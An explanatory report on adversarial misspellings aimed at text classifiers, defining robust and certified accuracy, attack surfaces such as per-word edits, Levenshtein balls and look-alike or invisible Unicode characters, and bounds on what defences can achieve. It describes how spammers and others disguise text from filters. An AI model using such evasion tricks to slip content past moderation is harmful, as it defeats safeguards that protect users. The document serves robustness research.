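# The accuracy cost of defending text classifiers against adversarial typos

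## What adversarial typos are and how accuracy under attack is measured

A text classifier is a program that assigns each text to one of a fixed set of categories, such as spam or legitimate mail, abusive or acceptable comment, and favourable or unfavourable review. Developers collect texts that people have already labelled, and a learning algorithm adjusts the program until its answers match the labels as often as possible. The classifier is a function f that takes a text x and returns a label f(x). The answer is correct when f(x) equals y, the label that a competent human reader would give.

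An adversarial typo is a misspelling chosen because it changes a classifier's output while human readers still understand the text. Pruthi, Dhingra and Lipton (2019), in *Combating Adversarial Misspellings with Robust Word Recognition*, attacked classifiers of film reviews. One classifier rated the sentence "A triumph, relentless and beautiful in its downbeat darkness" positive. Changing "beautiful" to "beuatiful" made the rating negative, as did changing "downbeat" to "dwnbeat". Of 50 altered reviews that had fooled a classifier, 48 still conveyed the right sentiment to people, compared with 49 of 50 unaltered reviews. The sample is small, but the result fits older reading research, in which people coped well with jumbled letters inside a word as long as the first and last letters stayed in place.

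### Who misspells words on purpose

Anyone who wants to get a message past an automatic filter has a reason to misspell it. Spammers were doing this long before the current generation of classifiers, and Pruthi and colleagues also point to internet users who respell words to get round censorship. Sperduti and Moreo (2025), in *Misspellings in Natural Language Processing*, a survey of the field, add hate speech that its writers disguise from content moderation. (Plenty of deliberate misspelling is harmless. Somebody who types "wooooow" is not evading anything.)

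How common the trick is depends on the sample. For *BitAbuse*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025) collected emails that recipients had reported to a website about Bitcoin fraud between 2017 and 2022. Of 325,580 sentences, 26,591 (about 8%) contained characters that the senders had replaced with look-alikes. For *Measuring Modern Phishing Tactics*, Dalmiere, Zhou and colleagues (2025) inspected 386 phishing emails that users of a French reporting service had flagged in 2024, and found look-alike letters in only one. In 181 of the emails (47%), the senders had put the message inside an image, which a text-only filter would miss even if typos could never fool it. Dalmiere and colleagues counted ten kinds of disguise, but ordinary misspellings were not among them, so their frequency in that sample is unknown. Attackers do have a motive to use typos, but they also have other ways to evade filters.

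The misspellings that researchers generate also differ from the ones people type. *TextBugger*, a well-known program, generates adversarial misspellings automatically. According to *Perturbations in the Wild* (2022), only 51.6% of TextBugger's offensive misspellings appeared in real comments on Reddit, and 7.1% in comments on news sites. Tests with such programs therefore measure what attackers could do, which is more than they have done so far.

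### How one changed letter reaches the classifier

Modern classifiers are neural networks, which compute with numbers. A separate program called a tokenizer first splits the text into units called tokens and looks each one up in a fixed list, the vocabulary. Each vocabulary entry has its own row of numbers, learned in training, and the network receives only these rows. How much damage a typo does depends on the size of the tokens.

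Swapping the last two letters of "doctor" gives "doctro". *TokSuite* (Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues, 2025), a comparison of fourteen tokenizers, lists how several of them split the two spellings. The word-level row below shows what a plain list of whole words would produce.

| Type of input | "doctor" | "doctro" |
|---|---|---|
| Word-level | doctor | (unknown word) |
| Subword, tokenizer of multilingual BERT | doctor | doc + tro |
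| Subword, tokenizer of GPT-4o | doctor | doct + ro |
| Subword, tokenizer of Llama 3.2 | doctor | do + ct + ro |
| Character-level, tokenizer of ByT5 | d + o + c + t + o + r | d + o + c + t + r + o |

When a classifier takes whole words as input, a typo removes all the information the word carried. "Doctro" is not in the vocabulary, so it gets the same catch-all entry as every other unlisted string, and the network can use only the neighbouring words.

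Subword tokenizers split unfamiliar words into known pieces instead of replacing them with a blank. A common method, byte-pair encoding, builds a vocabulary of a set size by starting from single symbols and repeatedly merging the pair that occurs most often together in a large body of text. Frequent words end up as single entries, while rare strings stay in pieces. Most misspellings are rare, although a very frequent one, such as "teh", can get its own entry if the text came from the web. So "doctro" reaches the network as "doc" and "tro". The numbers representing these pieces were learned from other words that contained them, and nothing in the input marks the pieces as a damaged "doctor".

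Character-level input keeps every letter of a misspelled word, but it isn't necessarily the safest input against an attacker. Suppose an attacker can make one edit to "beautiful", either swapping two neighbouring letters, dropping a letter or adding one, and must leave the "b" and the "l" in place. This gives 214 different spellings. A word-level classifier receives nearly all of them as the same unknown word, so the attacker can do little more than effectively delete "beautiful". A character-level classifier receives 214 different inputs, and the attack succeeds if any one of them produces the wrong answer. In experiments by Pruthi and colleagues, the word-level model was the most robust to edits chosen by an attacker, and the character-level and subword models were the least robust.

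### Four ways to count correct answers

Any claim about robustness must specify what the attacker may do. The attack surface B(x) is the set of all texts that the attacker may produce from a text x. It normally includes x itself, since the attacker can leave the text unchanged. The definitions below come from *Robust Encodings* (Jones, Jia and colleagues, 2020). E is the average over texts and their correct labels, and **1**[…] equals 1 when the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise.

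Standard accuracy is the share of unaltered texts that the classifier gets right:

$$\mathrm{acc}_{\mathrm{std}}(f) = \mathbb{E}\,\mathbf{1}[f(x)=y]$$

Robust accuracy is the share of texts that it gets right under every permitted edit. The minimum does the work here, because one bad spelling brings the whole text down to 0:

$$\mathrm{acc}_{\mathrm{rob}}(f) = \mathbb{E}\min_{\tilde{x}\in B(x)}\mathbf{1}[f(\tilde{x})=y]$$

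Attack accuracy is the share still right after one particular attack a, a procedure that picks a single altered text a(x) from B(x):

$$\mathrm{acc}_{\mathrm{attack}}(f;a) = \mathbb{E}\,\mathbf{1}[f(a(x))=y]$$

Certified accuracy is the share for which somebody has a proof. Let c(x, y) be 1 if a checking procedure has proved that f gives the answer y on every text in B(x), and 0 if it has not:

$$\mathrm{acc}_{\mathrm{cert}}(f) = \mathbb{E}\,c(x,y)$$

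Ten invented film reviews show how much the four can differ. In this example, the attacker may swap, drop or add one inner letter in one word of each review, but the attack in use tries only swaps and skips reviews the classifier already gets wrong.

| Review | Right as written | Right after the swap attack | Right under every permitted edit | Proved right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A warm, clever comedy | yes | yes | yes | yes |
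| Dreadful acting throughout | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| I laughed the whole way home | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Nothing in it works | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Beautiful and sad | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Slow, noisy and pointless | yes | yes | yes | no |
| A triumph for its young cast | yes | yes | no ("trumph") | no |
| Tedious beyond belief | yes | no ("tedoius") | no | no |
| Charming from first to last | yes | no ("chamring") | no | no |
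| Not half as bad as I feared | no | no | no | no |
| **Total** | **90%** | **70%** | **60%** | **40%** |

The attack missed "trumph" because it never dropped a letter. Any attack that stops short of trying everything can miss something in this way, and it can never do worse damage than the worst permitted edit, so attack accuracy is an upper bound on robust accuracy. A stronger attack pushes the figure down towards the truth. Certified accuracy errs in the other direction. "Beautiful and sad" really does survive every permitted edit, but the checking procedure failed to prove it. Such procedures often reason about a larger and simpler set of inputs that contains B(x), and the classifier may go wrong somewhere in the surplus. A valid proof never covers a text that some permitted edit would break, so certified accuracy is a lower bound:

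$$\mathrm{acc}_{\mathrm{cert}} \le \mathrm{acc}_{\mathrm{rob}} \le \mathrm{acc}_{\mathrm{attack}}$$

Papers on attacks often report an attack success rate instead, which is the share of originally correct answers that the attack overturns. In this example, it is two out of nine, or 22%. The calculation excludes the tenth review because the classifier got it wrong before the attack, so readers also need the standard accuracy to work out the attack accuracy from the success rate.

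Computing robust accuracy exactly is feasible when the attacker may make only one edit per review. But if the attacker may alter every word at once, a ten-word review with 200 permitted spellings for each word has 200¹⁰ versions, about 10²³. Unless the classifier's structure makes the problem smaller, researchers have to settle for an upper or lower bound, which can be loose. *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance* (2025) reports a standard accuracy of 65.23% for one classifier of news topics and a certified accuracy of 32.33% against a single character edit. Those two numbers alone are not enough to tell whether the classifier is fragile or the proof method is weak.

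Terms also vary between papers. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019), which studies image classifiers, defines certified accuracy as the share of test inputs that are both correct and robust, and estimates a lower bound on it. This report calls that share robust accuracy.

### Random typing errors and chosen ones

*Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors* (2025) sorts accidental typing errors into four types: hitting a neighbouring key instead of the right one, hitting an extra key, missing a key, and swapping two letters. Attackers use much the same four operations, but they choose which word to change and which edit to make.

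The choice of word matters because most words in a text contribute little to its label. *NoisyHate* (2023) gives the example of an abusive sentence about vegans, in which misspelling "I" or "those" might well leave a hate-speech filter's answer unchanged. Random errors fall mostly on words like these, while an attacker targets more informative ones. In a 2007 experiment that Sperduti and Moreo describe, random errors in up to 40% of the words hurt the sorting of documents by topic less than expected. The experimenters guessed that many of the damaged words carried little information and that plenty of other clues remained.

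How the edit is chosen matters because a test with random typos measures an average over B(x), while robust accuracy takes the minimum. Suppose a review has 200 permitted spellings and the classifier fails on one. A random choice among them hits that spelling once in 200 tries on average, so the review scores 99.5% in the random test. An attacker who can try all 200 always finds it, so the review scores 0. If the random typos stay within B(x), the random test still gives an upper bound on robust accuracy, but usually a very loose one.

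Two experiments with BERT, a language model from 2018 that researchers adapt to a task by further training, show how much more harm chosen typos can do than ordinary ones. Both used film reviews from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank. *Beyond Clean Accuracy* (Tang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) added simulated typing errors at a rate of 40%, and BERT lost 20.4% of its standard accuracy. Pruthi and colleagues altered a single chosen character per review, and BERT's accuracy fell from 90.3% to 45.8%, a loss of about half. The set-ups differ in their details, but hardly by enough to explain why one chosen edit did more harm than many simulated errors.

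The ranking of model designs can also differ between random typos and edits chosen by an attacker. In *KOMBO* (2026), a study of Korean text, random typos did the most damage to models with larger units such as subwords and the least to models with small ones. Pruthi and colleagues saw nearly the reverse under chosen edits, although the models and languages differ too much for a controlled comparison. Altıntaş and colleagues ran a more controlled comparison and found weaker evidence that small units help. They trained fourteen models that differ only in their tokenizers. Under everyday noise in several languages, the model with byte-level input, which for English amounts to letters, lost 18% of its accuracy, against an average of 22%. On English typos alone it had no advantage (17% against 15%).

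Training on random typos does not prepare a classifier for typos that an attacker chooses. When Pruthi and colleagues gave BERT extra training on randomly misspelt reviews, its accuracy under their one-character attack was 41.0%, compared with 45.8% for the undefended model.

### Why a defence can hurt on clean text

Defences that work against typos chosen by an attacker mostly do so by making the classifier ignore differences in spelling, some of which matter. One defence from Pruthi and colleagues replaces any word it doesn't recognise with a neutral word such as "a". This removes many of the attacker's options, but it also erases correctly spelt names, and standard accuracy on a paraphrase recognition task fell from 89.0% to 84.0% (on only 200 examples). Jones and colleagues describe a similar tension for encodings, which replace the text with a coarser code before classification. The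 code should have stability, meaning that a text and its misspelt versions get the same code, and fidelity, meaning that different texts get different codes. Giving every text the same code would achieve perfect stability, but the classifier could no longer tell texts apart.

Some of the accuracy loss is unavoidable. A classifier that sorts sentences by topic should label "The trial ended early" as law and "The trail ended early" as hiking, but swapping two neighbouring letters turns the first into the second. If the attacker may make that swap, no classifier can be right on both sentences under every permitted edit. How often real texts collide like this is a separate question. A defence can also lose accuracy because its encoding merges two words that the task needs to distinguish, or because training produces a worse classifier than the encoding allows. Research on images has faced the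 same uncertainty. Zhang and Sun (2024), in *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors*, note that training for provable robustness noticeably lowers accuracy, and that it was unclear whether a fundamental limit explained the drop. Similarly, when a defence against typos loses five or ten points of accuracy on correctly spelt text, that figure alone does not show how much of the loss is due to the task, the encoding or the training.

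## How the attacker's permitted edits are defined

Experimenters decide which edits an attacker may make, such as turning "trial" into "trail". Some allow one or two misspelt words in a text, some allow a misspelling in every word, and some count changed characters regardless of word boundaries. Robust accuracies measured under different rules aren't comparable.

### One edit per word

Pruthi and colleagues treat a text as a sequence of words and let the attacker make four kinds of edit: swap two neighbouring letters, drop a letter, add a letter, or replace a letter with one next to it on the keyboard. All four apply only to a word's inner letters. The attacker may edit only one or two words per text, and may not edit stopwords (very common words such as "the" and "of") or any word shorter than four letters.

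To write this down, let B(w) be the set of permitted spellings of a word w, including w itself. For a text x with words x₁, …, x_L and a limit of b edited words, the attack surface is

$$B_b(x)=\{(\tilde{x}_1,\dots,\tilde{x}_L) : \tilde{x}_i\in B(x_i)\ \text{for all } i,\ \ \tilde{x}_i\neq x_i\ \text{for at most } b \text{ words}\}$$

When the attacker was allowed one edit (b = 1), Pruthi and colleagues tried every permitted edit until one changed the classifier's answer. For two edits (b = 2), they kept the single edit that lowered the classifier's confidence most, then tried every edit in the remaining words. This search can miss a pair of edits that works only in combination, so their two-edit results are upper bounds on robust accuracy.

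Jones and colleagues removed the limit b. In their per-word one-edit attack, the attacker may choose a spelling for each word independently, so the attack surface is a product of the per-word sets:

$$B(x)=B(x_1)\times B(x_2)\times\dots\times B(x_L)$$

This definition also lets the attacker use any letter as a replacement and edit short words and stopwords. The first and last letters of each word still have to stay, so "The movie was miserable" can become "thae mvie wis misreable" but not "th movie as miserable".

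A word with m inner letters, no two neighbouring ones the same, has 26(2m + 1) possible spellings, including the unchanged word. The attacker can drop an inner letter in m ways, replace one in 25m ways and swap two neighbours in m − 1 ways. An added letter can go into any of m + 1 gaps, which gives 26(m + 1) options, but m of these are duplicates because doubling an inner letter produces the same spelling whether the copy goes before or after it.

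| Word | Add | Drop | Replace | Swap | Unchanged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | 51 | 1 | 25 | 0 | 1 | 78 |
| movie | 101 | 3 | 75 | 2 | 1 | 182 |
| was | 51 | 1 | 25 | 0 | 1 | 78 |
| miserable | 201 | 7 | 175 | 6 | 1 | 390 |

Multiplying the totals gives 431,842,320 versions of a four-word sentence, the figure that Jones and colleagues report. If the attacker could edit at most two of the four words in the same ways, there would be 164,843 versions.

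The gap widens with length. Jones and colleagues also counted variants for the film reviews in SST-2, the two-label version of the Stanford Sentiment Treebank. A review has an average of 5 million variants when the attacker may edit two words and 10⁹⁷ when the attacker may edit all of them, though the larger average mostly reflects the longest reviews. *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models* (Abad Rocamora, Wu and colleagues, 2024) reports an average of about 214 edit positions per SST-2 sentence, which corresponds to 106 characters. By the formula above, a text of that length has at most about 10⁵¹ variants.

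Allowing an attacker to edit more words does not necessarily make the attack much more damaging. When Jones and colleagues limited the attacker to editing four words per text, attacks on their own defended classifiers did as much damage as when the attacker could edit every word.

### Reordering the inner letters

Some experiments let the attacker put a word's inner letters in any order but make no other changes. "Movie" then has six possible spellings: movie, moive, mvoie, mvioe, miove and mivoe. A word with m different inner letters has m! spellings (fewer if letters repeat), so "miserable" has 5,040 and the four-word sentence has 30,240.

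If an attacker can only reorder a word's inner letters, the permitted spellings depend only on the first letter, the last letter and the collection of letters between them. Two words therefore have either exactly the same permitted spellings, as "trial" and "trail" do, or none in common. If the attacker can instead make any single edit, two words can share some permitted spellings but not others. In an example from Jones and colleagues, "at" and "aunt" can both become "aut", although a single edit can't turn "at" into "aunt".

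### Counting characters across the whole text

The Levenshtein distance d(S, S′) is the least number of character insertions, deletions and replacements that turns a text S into S′. It has a recursive definition. If both texts begin with the same character, remove it from both and continue. Otherwise, pay for one edit and take the cheapest way to go on:

$$d(S,S')=\begin{cases}|S| & \text{if } S' \text{ is empty}\\ |S'| & \text{if } S \text{ is empty}\\ d(S_{2:},S'_{2:}) & \text{if } S_1=S'_1\\ 1+\min\{d(S_{2:},S'_{2:}),\ d(S_{2:},S'),\ d(S,S'_{2:})\} & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

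Here |S| is the length of S, and S₂: is S without its first character. The three options in the last line stand for a replacement, a deletion and an insertion. The attack surface, called a Levenshtein ball, consists of all texts within distance k of the original:

$$B^{\mathrm{Lev}}_k(x)=\{\tilde{x} : d(x,\tilde{x})\le k\}$$

Abad Rocamora and colleagues derive its size by adding an empty slot before, between and after the characters of a text. A text of n characters then has 2n + 1 positions. Any single edit amounts to choosing a position and putting into it either a character of the alphabet or nothing. With an alphabet of |Γ| symbols, that gives

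$$|B^{\mathrm{Lev}}_1(x)|\le(|\Gamma|+1)(2n+1)$$

For 100 characters and 27 symbols (the letters and the space), the bound is 28 × 201 = 5,628. The true number is at most 5,328, because the calculation counts some texts repeatedly, including the unchanged text 201 times. Their general bound grows exponentially with k, from about 32 million for k = 2 to about 10³⁸ for k = 10, the limit they used for attacks on SST-2.

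The definition has no operation for swapping adjacent letters, so changing "trial" to "trail" counts as two edits. It counts as one under the rules used by Pruthi and colleagues and by Jones and colleagues.

Limits on "edit distance" differ in which operations they allow and what unit they count. *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance* points out that earlier methods of exact proof covered only replacements, because an insertion or deletion changes the length of the text. *AdaptDel* (2025), a paper on provable robustness, defines the distance for any chosen subset of the three operations. With deletions alone, an attacker can turn "beautiful" into "beutiful" but can't reverse the change. *AdaptDel* also counts tokens instead of characters. "Doctro" is two character edits away from "doctor", two token edits away with multilingual BERT's tokenizer, and three with Llama 3.2's,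 so a guarantee for two edits can cover this typo under the first two counts but not the third.

### Characters that look the same or don't show at all

Unicode, the standard that assigns each character a number, contains many characters that readers can't tell apart. The Latin "a" and the Cyrillic "а" look alike on most screens, but a classifier receives different numbers for them. Other characters, such as the zero-width space, take up no room on the screen. In *Modeling the Attack*, Teja, Yadagiri and colleagues (2025) tested detectors of AI-written text against edits using both kinds of character, as well as ordinary typos and changes to case and punctuation.

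For look-alikes, let H(c) be the set of characters that look like c, including c itself. If the attacker may replace any character of the text, the attack surface has

$$|B(x)|=|H(c_1)|\times|H(c_2)|\times\dots\times|H(c_n)|$$

members. One look-alike for each of 100 characters would already give 2¹⁰⁰ versions, or about 10³⁰. Invisible characters have no natural limit, since an attacker can keep adding them until the experimenter imposes a maximum. Neither trick changes what a reader sees, so the meaning is safe.

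A Levenshtein ball includes these tricks only if its alphabet contains the characters they use. Abad Rocamora and colleagues used the characters that already occurred in each dataset, which excludes any look-alike that doesn't appear there. If the alphabet contained 150,000 Unicode characters instead of 27, the bound for a 100-character text at distance 1 would rise from 5,628 to about 30 million.

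### Which attack covers which edits

The table shows how unevenly the rules treat particular edits.

| Edit | One edit in up to two words | One edit in every word | Free inner order | Levenshtein, k = 1 | Levenshtein, k = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| trial → trail | yes | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Tom → Tim | no (short word) | yes | no | yes | yes |
| was → as | no | no | no | yes | yes |
| the movie → themovie | no | no | no | yes | yes |
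| miserable → mlbaresie | no | no | yes | no | no |
| the movie was miserable → thae mvie wis misreable | no | yes | no | no | no |
| Latin a → Cyrillic а | no | no | no | only with a larger alphabet | only with a larger alphabet |

The per-word surface never contains the Levenshtein ball, because even at k = 1 the ball includes texts with a space deleted, such as "Themovie was miserable", which the per-word attacker may not produce. At small values of k, the ball also leaves out some texts in the per-word surface. "Thae mvie wis misreable" is five character edits from "The movie was miserable", so it lies outside the ball until k reaches 5. Once k reaches twice the number of words, the ball contains the whole per-word surface, because each permitted edit to a word amounts to at most two character edits.

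This matters when comparing defences, because a classifier with high robust accuracy against the per-word attack, which allows 10⁹⁷ variants, may still misclassify a text when one space is deleted.

### Why the outer letters usually stay

Abad Rocamora and colleagues list five restrictions that earlier work placed on attackers: they could not edit a word twice, change its first letter, change its last letter, edit words under four letters, or use characters other than lowercase English letters. They attribute all five to Pruthi and colleagues and to Jones and colleagues. That isn't quite right, since Jones and colleagues turn "the", a three-letter word, into "thae".

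The restrictions on letter position come from research on reading. Both groups cite Graham Rawlinson's unpublished 1976 doctoral thesis at the University of Nottingham. Rawlinson found that randomising the letters in the middle of words had little or no effect on skilled readers' understanding. One fast reader noticed only four or five errors in a page of muddled text. Most people know the idea from a jumbled message that spread online in 2003 and credited it to Cambridge University.

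Both groups also cite a web page by Matt Davis of the MRC Cognition and Brain Sciences Unit in Cambridge, but Davis wrote it to correct that message. He calls the claim that only the outer letters matter "clearly wrong". Most people can read the message's opening, "Aoccdrnig to a rscheearch at Cmabrigde Uinervtisy". His page gives an alternative, "Arcdocnig to racreesh at Cragdimbe Utinsivery", which also keeps the outer letters in place but is much harder to read.

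Davis explains why the original was so readable. Words of two or three letters can't change when the outer letters stay fixed, so most function words survived and preserved the grammar. Many swaps involved neighbouring letters, and none of the jumbled words spelled another word. The text was also fairly predictable.

In *Raeding wrods with jubmled lettres*, Rayner, White and colleagues (2006) measured how much jumbled letters impair reading. Thirty students read eighty sentences while a device tracked their eye movements. In the altered sentences, about 40% of the words had two neighbouring letters swapped.

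| Position of the swap | Example | Words per minute | Loss of speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | problem | 255 | – |
| Inner letters | probelm | 227 | 11% |
| End of the word | problme | 189 | 26% |
| Beginning of the word | rpoblem | 163 | 36% |

*Individual differences and the transposed letter effect during reading*, from 2024, cites a further experiment with the same pattern and moves only inner letters for that reason. The evidence therefore supports treating inner letters as the place where a swap disrupts reading least, but it gives much less support for excluding other edits from those the attacker may make. Rayner and colleagues' readers answered comprehension questions with high accuracy, although half of them reported a few words they hadn't understood. A spammer may therefore accept edits that make readers take a third longer.

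The research also fits some of the permitted edits poorly. Rayner and colleagues tested swaps, and they describe a 1975 experiment in which replacing letters harmed reading far more. Reading time doubled when inner letters were replaced with similar-looking ones ("pncblem") and tripled when the new letters looked different ("prkylem"). These examples replace two letters in a word, which is harsher than one edit. Still, findings about swaps don't justify assuming that readers will overlook any replaced letter, and the per-word attack can replace an inner letter with any of the 25 others.

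Rayner and colleagues altered only content words longer than four letters, and they expected readers to have more difficulty if every word were altered. Pruthi and colleagues stay closer to those conditions by barring edits to short words and stopwords. The per-word attack can misspell any word, including "the" and "was", and the reading experiments don't show that readers cope with that as easily.

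Nguyen and Chen (2023) conclude in *FiRo* that researchers disagree about how much character noise readers notice. They therefore measure accuracy at several levels, from zero to seven altered words, and warn that results at the high levels should be treated with caution.

How noticeable an edit can be also depends on the attacker's situation. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (2020) treats "non-suspicion", the requirement that a text should appear unmodified, as a separate constraint. A sentence that seems normal in a young child's homework may look odd in an academic paper. People who download an illegally copied document know it has been altered and don't care as long as they can read it. Abad Rocamora and colleagues call the customary restrictions on edits unrealistic. These restrictions protect the meaning of every word, but an attacker on a sentence classifier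 only needs to preserve the overall message. Defences that depend on the restrictions perform badly when an attacker ignores them.

### When an edit changes the correct answer

Robust accuracy compares the classifier's prediction for every altered text with the original text's label, which is fair only if no permitted edit changes the correct label. If an edit changes the meaning enough to change that label, a correct prediction is counted as an error.

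Nguyen and Chen give an example from natural language inference, a task in which the classifier must decide whether a second sentence follows from a first, contradicts it or does neither. The sentences are "Tom testified against John" and "Tom refused to turn on his friend", and the correct label is "contradiction". Changing "Tom" to "Tim" in the second sentence makes the two sentences about different people. "Neutral" is then arguably the right answer, but the evaluation would count it as an error. The per-word attack permits this edit, and so does a Levenshtein ball of any size. Pruthi and colleagues' rules would also permit it, because "o" and "i" are neighbours on the keyboard, if "Tom" had more than three letters.

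Permitted edits can turn longer words into other real words too. Swapping two adjacent letters changes "causal" to "casual" and "trial" to "trail", and all the word-based rules above permit both changes. A classifier that looks for claims about causes should give different answers to "a causal link" and "a casual link". But someone who reads about "a casual link between smoking and cancer" will probably suspect a typo and recover the intended word, whereas nothing in "The trail ended early" suggests an error. The correct label after an edit can therefore depend on the rest of the text, which a list of permitted letter changes can't account for.

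Pruthi and colleagues chose to test sentiment analysis and paraphrase detection on the grounds that one or two character edits don't change the correct labels in those tasks. This is plausible for sentiment, and their small test with human readers supports it. It's more doubtful for paraphrase detection, since a single word can determine whether two sentences mean the same thing. Two of the six datasets Jones and colleagues used are for natural language inference, and they had no rule against edits that produce another word. Some of the errors counted in their robust accuracy may therefore be correct predictions for the edited text.

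Abad Rocamora and colleagues chose character edits partly because attacks that replace whole words often change the meaning of the sentence. They cite a report in which 56.5% of such attacks did so.

One remedy is to forbid edits that create a new English word. Abad Rocamora, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness in Both Domains*, adopted this rule from work on image generators, where changing one letter of a prompt could put a different object in the picture. The attack surface becomes a Levenshtein ball with some texts removed:

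$$B(x)=\{\tilde{x} : d(x,\tilde{x})\le k \ \text{ and }\ \tilde{x} \text{ contains no new English word}\}$$

Their experiment shows that allowing invalid edits can reduce accuracy. They used CLIP, a model that converts images and captions into comparable lists of numbers and can classify a picture by finding the caption that fits best. They trained the part that processes text to give a caption and its misspelt versions similar numbers. Training without the rule lowered accuracy on unaltered photographs from 74.7% to 65.5%. Adding the rule made the drop much smaller, with a similar improvement in robustness to typos. A likely reason for the larger drop is that unrestricted training teaches the model to treat captions for different objects as the same caption. The experiment measured image classification, so the size of the effect may not carry over to text classifiers, but it is direct evidence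 that a badly chosen set of permitted edits can by itself reduce accuracy.

The rule is a rough filter. It removes edits that change "trial" to "trail" or "casual" to "causal", but whether it removes "Tom" to "Tim" depends on whether the word list contains names. It also removes harmless edits, such as changing "salt and vinegar" to "slat and vinegar", which few readers would misunderstand. It doesn't remove misspellings that aren't words but could stand for several. Davis's page includes an example constructed by a correspondent, Clive Tooth, "The sprehas had ponits and patles", which might mean that the sherpas had pitons and plates, or that the shapers had points and pleats. Both originals have this jumbled sentence in their attack surfaces, and if they belong to different categories, the jumbled version has no single correct label.

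## When robustness must cost accuracy and when it need not

The errors of a defended classifier can come from the task, the encoding or the training, and a simple sum separates the three shares.

Call a classifier robustly right on a text x if it gives the correct label on every text in B(x). Let R\* be the highest robust accuracy that any classifier could reach on a set of texts. Let R_α be the highest that any classifier could reach if it received the texts through an encoding α, and let R be the robust accuracy of the classifier that somebody actually trained. The shortfall from 100% then splits into three parts, none of which can be negative:

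$$1-R=\underbrace{(1-R^*)}_{\text{task}}+\underbrace{(R^*-R_\alpha)}_{\text{encoding}}+\underbrace{(R_\alpha-R)}_{\text{training}}$$

Suppose R\* is 96%, R_α is 90% and R is 80%. Of the 20 missing points, 4 are due to the task, 6 to the encoding and 10 to training, which here covers everything after the encoding, including the choice of network and the amount of data. Better training could recover at most those 10 points. Recovering the 4 points due to the task would require a different list of permitted edits or a different set of categories.

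### Two texts with different labels

The task's share of the accuracy loss depends on how the attack surface of a text x with label y relates to that of a text x′ with a different label y′.

Suppose first that x′ lies in B(x). A classifier that is robustly right on x must answer y on everything in B(x), which includes x′. It therefore gets x′ wrong even when nobody has attacked it. "The trial ended early" and "The trail ended early" are in this position under the per-word one-edit attack, and the swap works in both directions. A classifier can tell the two apart and be right on both as written, or it can be robustly right on one of them and wrong on the other. Robustness here has a price in standard accuracy. (If an edit works in only one direction, the price depends on which text the classifier protects. Under the rules of Pruthi and colleagues, an attacker can turn "form" into "from" but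 not back, because "from" is a stopword. Protecting the text with "from" costs nothing on the text with "form" as written.)

Now suppose that neither text lies in the other's surface, but a third text lies in both. "Free cancer advice" belongs under health and "Free career advice" under jobs. No single edit turns "cancer" into "career", but replacing one letter turns either into "caneer". The classifier has to give "Free caneer advice" one label, so it can be robustly right on at most one of the originals. It can still be right on both as written by labeling every text in the first one's surface "health" and the second text, which lies outside that surface, "jobs".

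If the two surfaces have no text in common, the classifier can assign y to every text in B(x) and y′ to every text in B(x′). The same construction works for a whole collection in which differently labelled texts never share an altered version. The classifier assigns each altered text the label of the originals it could have come from, which is unambiguous because those originals all have the same label. Robust accuracy is therefore 100%, and so is standard accuracy, because every text belongs to its own surface.

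| Relation between the texts | Example under the per-word attack | Most right as written | Most robustly right | Both at once? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One lies in the other's surface | trial / trail | 2 | 1 | no |
| The surfaces only overlap | cancer / career | 2 | 1 | yes |
| The surfaces are disjoint | delightful / dull | 2 | 2 | yes |

A limit on robust accuracy therefore need not lower accuracy on correctly spelt text. If no text in a collection lies in the surface of a text with a different label, a classifier can reach the best possible robust accuracy and still label every unaltered text correctly.

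A pair of sentences can move to a different row when the attack changes. "Trial" and "trail" are two character edits apart, so with a Levenshtein limit of k = 1, neither sentence lies in the other's ball. The balls still overlap, because deleting the "a" from either word gives "tril". At k = 2, each sentence lies in the other's ball.

The Levenshtein balls of radius k around two texts overlap exactly when the texts are at most 2k edits apart. If some text is within k edits of both, then at most 2k edits separate them. Conversely, if at most 2k edits separate them, a text halfway along the shortest sequence of edits between them is within k edits of each. A large k therefore creates many conflicts. Two texts of 20 characters or fewer are never more than 20 edits apart, so at k = 10, the limit that Abad Rocamora and colleagues used on SST-2, every favourable review of that length conflicts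 with every unfavourable one.

### From conflicting pairs to a ceiling

Two texts form a conflicting pair if their labels differ and their surfaces overlap, whether or not one lies inside the other's surface. A classifier fails to be robustly right on at least one text in each such pair. If a collection of n texts contains m conflicting pairs with no text in common, the failures are all different texts, and

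$$\mathrm{acc}_{\mathrm{rob}}(f)\le 1-\frac{m}{n}$$

If 1,000 texts contain forty conflicting pairs, and no text appears in more than one pair, no classifier can exceed 96% robust accuracy. Counting pairs that share texts would overstate the loss. For example, a text that conflicts with thirty others produces thirty conflicting pairs, but a classifier that fails on that one text may still be robustly correct on all the rest.

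For two categories, the largest possible m gives the exact optimum. Suppose each text is a point and a line connects each pair of conflicting texts. Every line must then touch at least one text on which the classifier fails. By König's theorem, a standard result about graphs of this kind, the smallest set of points that touches every line is the same size as the largest set of lines in which no two share a point. A classifier therefore needs to fail on only m texts. The other n − m do not conflict with each other, so the construction for disjoint surfaces yields a classifier that is robustly right on all of them.

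Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal (2019), in *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport*, proved a more general version that also covers infinite sets of inputs. They match each example of one category with an example of the other and score the pair 0 if their surfaces overlap and 1 if they don't. If C is the lowest possible average score and the two categories are equally common, the smallest possible error rate is (1 − C)/2. With 500 texts in each category and at most 40 separate conflicting pairs, C is 460/500 = 0.92, so the smallest possible error rate is 4% and the ceiling on accuracy is again 96%. Their experiments are on images, but the finite version of the theorem applies to any list of inputs with a rule for which ones conflict.

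### More than two categories

With three or more categories, 1 − m/n is still a valid ceiling but can be too high. For example, suppose a travel text, "Free camper advice", is added to the two above. "Cancer" and "camper" can both become "camcer", and "career" and "camper" can both become "cameer", but no spelling is within one edit of all three words. Any two of the three texts conflict, so a classifier can be robustly right on only one of them, or 33%. But the formula gives a ceiling of 67%, because only one pair can be formed without using a text twice.

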